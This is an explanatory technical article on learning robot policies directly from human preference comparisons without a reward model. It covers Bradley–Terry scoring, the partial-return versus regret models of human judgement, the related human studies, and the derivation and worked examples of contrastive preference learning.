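# Learning robot policies directly from preferences without an explicit reward model

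## The task: from compared behaviours to a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other machine that acts in steps, from judgements of the form "this attempt was better than that one". For language models, much the same approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, an engineer first trains a neural network, called a reward model, on these judgements to score how good each action is. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour with a high total score. In 2023 several groups proposed direct methods, which leave out the reward model and train the robot's controller, or something from which the controller can be derived, on the judgements themselves.

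Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to open a drawer. It has recordings from earlier controllers, but most show mediocre attempts in which the gripper misses the handle, or pulls and slips. A person looks at a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of short clips from these recordings and says which clip in each pair is better. The laboratory wants to use these answers to produce a controller that opens the drawer more reliably than the earlier ones. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of task in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They trained controllers until roughly half of the attempts succeeded, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and cut out clips of 64 steps for comparison.

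Comparisons are attractive when a task is hard to specify as a formula and hard to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies it without doing what the person wants. Demonstrations avoid the need for a formula, but a person may be unable to demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a nonhuman shape, even though they can often recognise a good attempt.

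### States, actions and values

At every time step the arm is in a state $s$ (joint angles and the position of the drawer, or a camera image) and takes an action $a$, such as a small movement of the gripper. The controller that training has to produce is a policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody writes down $r$ for the drawer, but researchers usually assume that the person judges as if such a function existed.

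The value $V(s)$ of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects on average from that state onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards, so that

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The advantage is the difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Under the best possible policy it becomes the optimal advantage, $A^*$, which measures how much an action loses against optimal behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the best policy opens the drawer after 20 steps. The state is then worth $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.818. A movement in the wrong direction delays the opening by two steps and brings the figure down to 0.802, so this movement has an optimal advantage of about −0.016.

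A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k)$, cut from a recording. A comparison is a label that marks which of two segments is preferred. The label comes from a person or from a program standing in for one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Their raters could also call a tie or decline to compare, and pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data.

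### From scores to probabilities

People are inconsistent, so a single comparison is only evidence about what they want. The standard way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is the exponential of a score $S$, the rule for two segments becomes

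$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

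Fitting a model to comparisons means adjusting the scores until the recorded labels become probable. The loss for one comparison is $-\log P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$, where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred segment two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, so several of the direct methods need an extra term in the loss.

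The formula does not specify how to score a segment, and the methods differ mostly in that choice. In the two-stage pipeline, the score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, with or without discounting. It could also be the negated regret, the discounted sum of the segment's optimal advantages. One weakness of the formula is that the judge's predicted error rate falls to zero as the gap between the segments' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues did not expect this of human raters, who sometimes press the wrong key, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

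### Training from a fixed store of recordings

Most work on direct methods is offline, meaning that the policy is trained on existing recordings without new trials on the robot. This is convenient, but a known danger is that the policy may give high probability to actions absent from the recordings. Such a policy will take the arm into states that the recordings do not cover, and without new trials this failure cannot be observed during training.

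The simplest offline technique is behaviour cloning, which treats control as supervised learning and maximises the average of $\log \pi(a|s)$ over the recorded pairs of state and action. This keeps the policy close to the data, but the policy also copies whatever the data contains. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) showed this on recordings of a simulated walker, where a cloned policy reproduced the movements of a rejected segment along with the rest. Researchers throughout the field still use behaviour cloning as a baseline and as the first phase of training, before they introduce the comparisons.

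Several of the direct methods also rest on a variant of reinforcement learning with the name maximum entropy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward. The maximum-entropy objective adds a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The term $-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)$ is large when the policy took an action to which it had given a low probability, so a policy that spreads its probability over more actions gets a larger bonus. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of this bonus, and as it goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, in proportion to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. At a temperature of 0.1, an action whose $Q$ is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 37% of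 the other's probability. The advantages can therefore be calculated from the optimal policy's probabilities, and vice versa, which makes it possible to skip the reward. Replacing $\log \pi(a|s)$ by $\log\,(\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s))$ turns the bonus into a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, usually one that imitates the recordings.

### The two-stage pipeline

The direct methods compete with the two-stage pipeline. The standard offline version of that pipeline, P-IQL, combines a reward model with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that estimates values only from actions in the recordings.

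1. Fit a reward network $\hat r(s,a)$ to the comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss and the partial return as the score.
2. Run this network over the recordings, so that every step gets a reward.
3. Train a critic, a network for $Q$, towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, and a value network for $V$ towards the upper part of the range of $Q$ over recorded actions.
4. Train the policy by behaviour cloning with weights, where a recorded action counts for more the further its $Q$ lies above $V$.

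Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, counted up to four networks in pipelines of this kind: the reward function, one or two critics, and the policy. P-IQL has five, because IQL uses a value network as well as two critics.

Each of these networks uses the output of an earlier one as its training target, so errors pass from one to the next. For example, the reward network might overrate some harmless fidgeting near the drawer by 0.01 per step. $Q$ adds up discounted rewards over the whole future, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99 a policy that fidgets for ever collects an extra $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, as much as the entire reward for opening the drawer. Because the policy is trained on the inflated $Q$, it becomes more likely to fidget. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the current policy's behaviour, so a rater who saw the fidgeting could reject it. An offline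 pipeline doesn't collect these new comparisons.

Some direct evidence suggests that the first stage is fragile. Hejna and Sadigh varied how long they trained the reward network and found that both too little and too much training made the final policy worse. Finding the right stopping point normally requires setting aside some comparisons for validation, and comparisons are the hardest data to collect. An and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward for a simulated hopping robot and found a poor match. This second finding seems to us weaker evidence than it looks, because quite different reward functions can share the same optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues relied on this fact when they let P-IQL learn an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the original reward.

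### Where the reward model came from

Some of the earliest work learned from preferences without fitting a reward. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank whole policies after the robot had demonstrated them. They described each demonstration by the share of time spent in different clusters of sensor and motor readings, fitted a weighted sum of these shares to the rankings, and searched for better policies by random variation and selection. The weighted sum scores a whole policy, though having a weight for each cluster makes it fairly close to a reward. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed an expert pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state. They assumed that the expert prefers the trajectory closer to what a hidden target policy would have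 done, and inferred that policy's parameters directly from the preferences. The expert in their experiments was a program. Christiano and colleagues then applied deep networks to the two-stage form, in which a reward model is fitted first and a policy is trained on it. They tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and a set of Atari games, and needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. This form became the default, and *PrefMoE* (2026) still describes preference-based reinforcement learning as fitting a reward model to comparisons.

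### What remains when the reward model goes

The phrase "without a reward model" has rather different meanings in the 2023 papers. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, removes the most, since its basic form has no network besides the policy. It scores a segment by the discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, so the comparisons train the policy directly.

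Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, keeps the critics, the value network and the policy. It can drop the reward network because the equation for $Q$ above can be solved for the reward, giving $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. IPL computes this implicit reward from $Q$ and $V$ and fits it to the comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh report a modest reduction in size of a fifth, from 348,426 parameters for their pipeline with a reward network to 278,537 for IPL. Removing a whole training run, along with its learning rate, architecture and stopping point, probably matters more in practice. But the implicit reward keeps shifting while the policy improves, and Hejna and Sadigh concede that this sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

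Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), from An and colleagues, still has two stages. (A later algorithm for diffusion policies has the same initials and is unrelated.) An and colleagues first train a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They then use it to label pairs from a much larger store of unlabelled recordings, and train the policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones. No network has to divide a segment's merit among its individual steps, and there is no $Q$ in which small errors could add up. But a wrong prediction still reaches the policy as a wrong label. The method also rounds each prediction to a yes or no, so one made with 51% confidence counts as much as one that is nearly certain.

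| Method | Networks in training | What the comparisons train |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | reward model, critics, value network, policy | the reward model |
| IPL | critics, value network, policy | the critics, through the implicit reward |
| DPPO | predictor for pairs of segments, policy | the predictor, whose labels then train the policy |
| CPL | policy | the policy |

The last row does not describe every CPL experiment. When Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 comparisons from real people, they too trained a predictor for pairs of segments and used it to label more data. They tested the policy-only form of CPL with thousands of segments and a program as the judge.

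### The benchmarks

The same few collections of simulated tasks come up in nearly every experiment.

- MetaWorld is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole; the usual measure is the percentage of successful attempts.
- D4RL is a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, and its most common tasks ask a simulated hopper, walker or "half-cheetah" to move forward without falling.
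- Adroit, which is part of D4RL, has a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that must handle a pen, among other jobs.
- Robomimic holds recordings of people steering a robot arm to lift a cube or to pick up and place a can, some from skilled operators only and some from a mixed group.

The labels also come from different sources. For Robomimic, the Adroit pen and several of the D4RL walking and hopping tasks, researchers mostly use comparisons that Changyeon Kim and colleagues collected from people, 100 to 500 for each set of recordings. On MetaWorld, a program labels the comparisons using a rule the experimenter chooses. Hejna and Sadigh marked the segment with the higher sum of true rewards as preferred, while Hejna and colleagues marked the one with the lower estimated regret.

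## Deciding what a comparison says: return or regret

What a person's choice between two clips says about the task depends on which score goes into the Bradley–Terry model. Most researchers use the partial return:

$$S_{\text{return}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

On this reading, the person adds up the rewards inside the clip and disregards whatever came before it or would come after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that this describes people poorly. They proposed the negated regret instead:

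$$S_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1} A^*(s_t,a_t) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Under ordinary reinforcement learning an optimal advantage is never above zero, so the highest possible score is 0, for a segment in which every action was optimal. If an action always has the same effect in the same state, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, and the score simplifies to

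$$S_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^{k} V^*(s_{k+1}) - V^*(s_1).$$

This is the partial return plus the discounted value of the state where the segment ended, minus the value of the state where it began.

### An example with a goal

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for the step that reaches a goal and 0 for every other step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Two segments, each two steps long, start four steps from the goal. In one the robot moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. Neither segment reaches the goal, so both partial returns are 0 and the return model predicts that a person will choose each segment half the time.

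Regret depends on the value of each position. A position four steps from the goal is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the best policy collects the reward on its fourth step. Positions five and six steps away are worth 0.656 and 0.590. Both steps towards the goal are optimal, so each has an advantage of 0. The first step away has an advantage of $0.9 \times 0.656 - 0.729 = -0.139$, and the second has $0.9 \times 0.590 - 0.656 = -0.125$. With the second step discounted, these sum to about −0.251, so the regret model predicts that a person will prefer the segment that approaches the goal 56% of the time.

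That is still close to a coin toss, but the figure depends on the scale of the reward. If we multiply the scores by 10, the prediction rises to 92%. The scale doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, only how consistently the judge picks it. The prediction also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a delay reduces the return much less, the regret of walking away falls to about 0.038, and the 92% becomes 59%. CPL treats the rater's discount factor as known, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation because it would be hard in practice to communicate one to a rater.

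The two models can also favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues describe a segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and the recording stops just before the crash. In a second segment, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape, which loses some reward. The first segment has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret. The models agree when two segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and the environment is deterministic. Segments from the middle of a recording do not meet these conditions.

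The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether or not the ticket wins, but its partial return is high if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### The delivery study

To find out how people judge segments, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. In the instructions, a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin adds $1, and a roadblock takes away $1. The subjects drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The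 researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 subjects and 1,812 comparisons.

They then measured how well each model predicted comparisons they had held back. The average loss was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly, the regret model gave the subjects' actual answers a probability of 57%, against 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. The gap is small, but no model could have had an average loss close to zero, because subjects could also answer "same", and any model's loss on such an answer is at least 0.69.

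A second analysis seems more persuasive. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in their partial returns, so that partial return predicts the same split of preferences for every pair in a group. Within these groups, subjects still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People who only added up the rewards inside each segment would not have shown this tendency.

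The choice of model also affected how well the learned policies drove. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected part of the data only to help the partial-return model, and without it that model's policies did worse than random moves.

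Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to robots. Nothing in the game happened by chance, so regret equaled the change in the van's prospects, and the subjects may have been judging results and positions rather than decisions. The subjects also knew the true reward, and the researchers could compute regret from it, which is impossible when a person judges a robot arm by a private idea of a good attempt.

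### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked how much a learner could infer from unlimited data. In their setup, a judge follows one of the two models and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. The learner then fits a reward under the same model. The model is identifiable if the fitted reward always has the same optimal policies as the judge's reward.

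The regret model is provably identifiable, with or without noise in the judge's answers, even if the learner does not know the discount factor. The proof uses the fact that regret has a known minimum of zero. The segments at the top of the judge's ranking have zero regret, so they are exactly the optimal segments, and together they identify the optimal actions in every state.

The partial return has no such guarantee. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the constant cannot be inferred from comparing them. In tasks that can end early, such a constant may change the best policy completely. For example, if a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, it should get there as quickly as possible, but adding 2 to the reward at every step makes it better never to reach the goal. Researchers can avoid this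 problem by making every attempt the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason so many do.

The partial-return model can also fail when outcomes are random and the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. A judge who follows the partial return without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so the labels can't show which action is better on average. A judge who follows regret would put both outcomes of the risky action above the safe one when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9. Errors would help the partial-return model here, because their frequency shows how far apart two scores are. A third failure occurs with single-step segments, where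 the discount factor drops out of the partial return and the learner has to get it from somewhere else.

These proofs give a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they don't establish that people do. Regret is also much harder to compute than return, because fitting a reward under this model requires the optimal values for that reward, which change with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of ready-made policies, with a reward that was a weighted sum of just six features, and still found the loss unstable. CPL avoids the calculation by replacing the advantage with the policy's log-probability.

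### When a reward model learns advantages

If people judge by regret, most two-stage pipelines have used the wrong preference model, yet many work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The reward network in such a pipeline is a function $g(s,a)$, trained so that its sum over a segment predicts the preference labels. If the labels follow the partial return, $g$ approximates the reward. If they follow regret, the same training makes $g$ approximate the optimal advantage, which the pipeline then treats as a reward in reinforcement learning.

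This does no harm if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, and only a policy that always acts optimally reaches it. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever discount factor the engineer chooses for the second stage. Learning may even become easier, because the advantage penalises the first wrong step immediately, while the true reward in the goal example stays at 0 until the robot arrives. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 grid worlds with an advantage fitted to 100,000 noiseless labels. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from that advantage than from the true reward.

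In principle, the second stage is then unnecessary, because the controller could take the action with the highest $g$ in each state. But for a robot arm with continuous actions, finding that action can require a difficult search.

Problems arise when the learned advantage contains errors. The labels also do not fix the overall level of $g$, so training does not force the best action in each state to score exactly 0. Suppose every value in the goal example comes out 0.1 too high. A step away from the goal and a step back should together score −0.139, but now score 0.061. If the second stage does not discount later rewards, the robot can repeat this detour forever and collect an unlimited total, so the best policy under $g$ never reaches the goal. If the values are too low, every further step lowers the total and the policy learns to end the episode quickly, which for a walking robot might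 mean falling over. Discounting weakens both effects. A controller that takes the action with the highest $g$ avoids them altogether, since adding a constant does not change which action scores highest.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of $g$ in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, and the results differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they could tell which use would do better from whether the optimal policy ended the episode and whether the most rewarding loop (a path that returns to its starting state) had a positive or negative total reward. Adding steps from after the end of an episode, where nothing happens and the reward is 0, partly fixed the problem by moving the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

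A two-stage pipeline could succeed even if people judge by regret, at least where episodes have a fixed length or the constant happens to be about right. Its success is therefore not evidence that people judge by partial return.

### What the judge has to know

To judge by regret, a person needs some idea of the best behaviour from every position in the clip. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that people with little expertise in the task are less likely to have this knowledge. They designed their own game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route from most squares was hard to work out. Regret still predicted people's answers better than the partial return did.

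A further hint comes from Christiano and colleagues, who fitted their reward models to partial returns. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) interpret the learned rewards as reflecting events that the raters expected to happen later. This suggests that the raters were looking past the end of the clip, which is evidence against the idea that they compared partial returns but doesn't show that they knew the optimal policy.

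Marklund and Van Roy think the regret model fails when the judge is wrong about how the world works. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of -1. One clip shows a single step to the left, towards the edge. The other shows two steps that bring the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first clip. Suppose the grid does not wrap around, and the learning algorithm uses the correct map and models the person as knowing it too. The algorithm can then fit the choice only with a large reward at the left edge, which treats the person's error about the map as a goal. A method that fits a policy directly to such labels would probably learn to go left.

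Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so the false belief about the grid ends up in $V$, and $r$ still captures the goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a suitable reward if the person prefers whichever clip has the better imagined continuation and the clip's effect on that imagined future eventually fades. It also works if the person judges by partial return.

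The bootstrapped return, however, loses the main advantage of direct methods, because it produces a reward function on which an engineer still has to run reinforcement learning. The regret model skips that stage by treating each comparison as information about which actions are optimal. The quality of that information depends on how well the judge knows the task.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between return and regret. Its score includes a version of $Q$, so it accounts for what happens later, but the judge only has to understand how the robot moves under the policy being evaluated. A person can learn this by watching clips and then extrapolate beyond them, though the extrapolation can be wrong. Learning how the robot moves seems a more reasonable demand on someone new to watching a robot arm, who may never have seen optimal behaviour.

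Results on MetaWorld help little with this question because a program labeled the comparisons. Hejna and colleagues estimated regret for those labels using a controller they had trained until it succeeded every time, and a laboratory that already had such a controller would not need the comparisons.

### Whether instructions change the answers

If people do not follow the model an algorithm assumes, it may be possible to change how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some subjects the partial return or the regret of each segment, taught others to work out one of these scores, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The table shows whether each intervention moved answers towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

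| What the subjects got | Subjects per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score next to each segment | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| A reworded question | 9 | yes, slightly | no significant change |

Displaying the score is a proof of concept, since it requires the true reward. Training subjects is feasible in practice, but the effect of regret training did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach the earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and the subjects trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing and following the rule than those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, untrained subjects' preferences fitted the regret model better than the preferences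 of subjects trained on partial return fitted the partial return model. This is some of the better evidence that people lean towards regret without prompting, though again nothing in the game depended on chance.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgement by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which "reflects better decision-making". They also tried the regret wording in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result, but again the change was not significant. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did move answers towards regret, although the researchers had written it to make people consider the change in the van's prospects.

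Labels that followed the taught preference model more closely did not always produce better rewards. Subjects trained to use partial return in the original game did use it, but a learner that assumed partial return did comparatively poorly with their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. Training for regret improved the learned reward in both games, even in the one where it had not measurably changed the subjects' answers. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and all the subjects had learned the true reward beforehand, so these experiments are a thin basis for advice about robot clips. The researchers suggest trying the methods in robotics next. A laboratory loses nothing by asking about decisions, but these results give only weak reasons to expect much from it.

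A labeller may also follow a rule set in advance. CPL did poorly on one set of human comparisons from D4RL, for a walker trained on mixed recordings, and Hejna and colleagues conjecture that those labels may not closely follow regret. They had learned from Changyeon Kim and colleagues, who collected the data, that a single user labelled the clips according to rules planned beforehand. Under a rule such as "prefer the walker that gets further", a labeller could favour a walker that is about to fall. This explanation is plausible, but it came after a disappointing result. Measuring how well return and regret each predict those labels would test it directly.

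## Turning comparisons into a policy loss: contrastive preference learning

CPL does not need to compute optimal advantages because, under the maximum-entropy objective, an action's optimal advantage equals the temperature times the action's log-probability under the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues substituted this formula into the Bradley–Terry model and obtained a loss that contains only the policy.

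### The optimal advantage as a log-probability

Take a single state with a finite number of actions, and suppose we know the optimal values $Q^*(s,a)$. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the best policy chooses the probabilities $m(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a m(a)\big(Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log m(a)\big).$$

Let $Z = \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ and $p(a) = e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}/Z$. Then $Q^*(s,a) = \alpha \log p(a) + \alpha \log Z$, and the expression becomes

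$$\alpha \log Z - \alpha \sum_a m(a) \log \frac{m(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. The best choice is therefore $m = p$, which gives the state a value of $V^*(s) = \alpha \log Z$. Taking the logarithm of $p$ gives

$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

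Hejna and colleagues credit this relation to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) states it for continuous actions, where $\pi^*$ is a probability density and an integral replaces the sum in $Z$.

Suppose three actions have optimal values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The optimal policy takes them with probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The state's value is 1.032, slightly more than that of its best action, because it includes the bonus for randomness. Subtracting 1.032 from each action's value gives advantages of −0.032, −0.132 and −0.532, which equal $\alpha$ times the logarithm of each action's probability.

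If the judge follows the regret model, the probability of each label depends on $A^*$. Hejna and colleagues replace $A^*$ with $\alpha \log \pi^*$ and then train a policy $\pi$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t-1}\log\pi(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t-1}\log\pi(a_t^-|s_t^-).$$

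At each training step, the program computes the policy's log-probability for each recorded action given its recorded state, adds these up for each segment and compares the two totals. It doesn't predict the next state or run the robot. The gradient raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment and lowers that of every action in the rejected one, weighted by $\alpha(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the policy currently gives to the recorded label. Comparisons that the policy already predicts well therefore have little effect. Poor actions in a preferred segment also gain probability at first, and training relies on other comparisons, in which similar actions appear in the rejected segment, to correct this.

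### Why fitting the advantage directly fails

Hejna and colleagues call it naive to fit an advantage network $g(s,a)$ and then derive a policy from it, because most functions are not the optimal advantage of any reward. The exponentials $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ are probabilities, so they must add up to 1 in every state, but fitting $g$ to the comparisons does not enforce this.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $g$ assigns the values 0, −1 and −2 to the three actions in some state. The exponentials of these values sum to about 1.50. Subtracting $\log 1.50$, about 0.41, from all three values makes the exponentials sum to 1, but other states need different corrections. The two segments in a comparison usually pass through different states, so correcting $g$ after training usually changes their scores by different amounts and may worsen its fit to the labels.

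Imposing the condition during training means computing the sum in every state of every segment. This is easy with three actions. With four continuous action dimensions and a coarse grid of 20 values for each, the sum requires 160,000 network evaluations per state, or about 20 million for one comparison between two clips of 64 steps. Haarnoja and colleagues, who worked with functions of this kind, estimated the integral from randomly sampled actions and trained another network to draw actions from the resulting policy.

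A policy network meets the condition automatically. For a Gaussian policy, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the density integrates to 1 whatever their values. Adding a nonzero constant $c$ to every log-probability would multiply the total probability by $e^c$, so the result would no longer be a policy. CPL therefore cannot learn the constant error that made the robot in the goal example repeat a detour forever.

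This convenience restricts the shape of the policy. The optimal policy can have several peaks, for example when an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, but a single Gaussian has only one and may put it on the obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues chose more general policies to represent such alternatives, which brought back the difficult integral.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the action is one-dimensional, the discount factor is 1, and the policy is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in every state. The log-density of an action $a$ is then $-2a^2 - 0.226$. A person prefers a segment with actions 0.2 and 0.1 to one with actions 0.8 and 0.6.

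| Segment | Actions | Log-densities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.306, −0.246 | −0.552 |
| Rejected | 0.8, 0.6 | −1.506, −0.946 | −2.452 |

The gap between the sums is 1.9. With $\alpha$ at 1, the policy predicts the person's choice with a probability of 87%, and the loss is 0.139. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the gap is scaled down to 0.19, the probability falls to 55%, and the loss rises to 0.603. To reach 87% at this lower temperature, the policy would need a gap of 19 between the log-densities, so it would have to favor the chosen behavior much more strongly to fit the same label equally well.

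If we let the mean $\mu$ vary and keep the standard deviation at 0.5, the gap is $1.9 - 4.4\mu$, so the loss falls as $\mu$ decreases. The slope of the loss at $\mu = 0$ is 0.57 with $\alpha$ at 1 and 0.20 with $\alpha$ at 0.1. Lowering the mean from zero moves it away from both the rejected and the preferred actions, since all of them are positive. The loss still falls because the log-density of a Gaussian changes faster the further an action lies from the mean. At $\mu = 0$, the two rejected actions contribute $-5.6$ to the slope of the gap, while the preferred actions contribute only 1.2. Behaviour cloning on the preferred segment would instead give a mean of 0.15. Narrowing the policy also lowers the loss. With the mean at zero, reducing the standard deviation to 0.4 would widen the gap from 1.9 to 2.97.

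A trained policy has a different mean in each state. If the four actions came from four clearly different states, the mean would move towards the preferred action in two of them and away from the rejected action in the other two. Because a network shares its weights between states, the actual update mixes these effects. Moving away from a rejected action also has no natural stopping point, so other comparisons or an extra loss term, such as the bias regularizer, must limit how far the mean moves.

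### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage for some reward. They prove that CPL always learns a consistent one, by taking $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$ itself as the reward, where $\pi_\theta$ is the learned policy. Under the maximum-entropy objective, any policy $\pi$ then collects on average, in each state it visits,

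$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\big] = -\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big).$$

This is at most zero, and it equals zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\theta$, so the learned policy is optimal for this reward. Every state has a value of zero, so the advantage and the reward are the same function.

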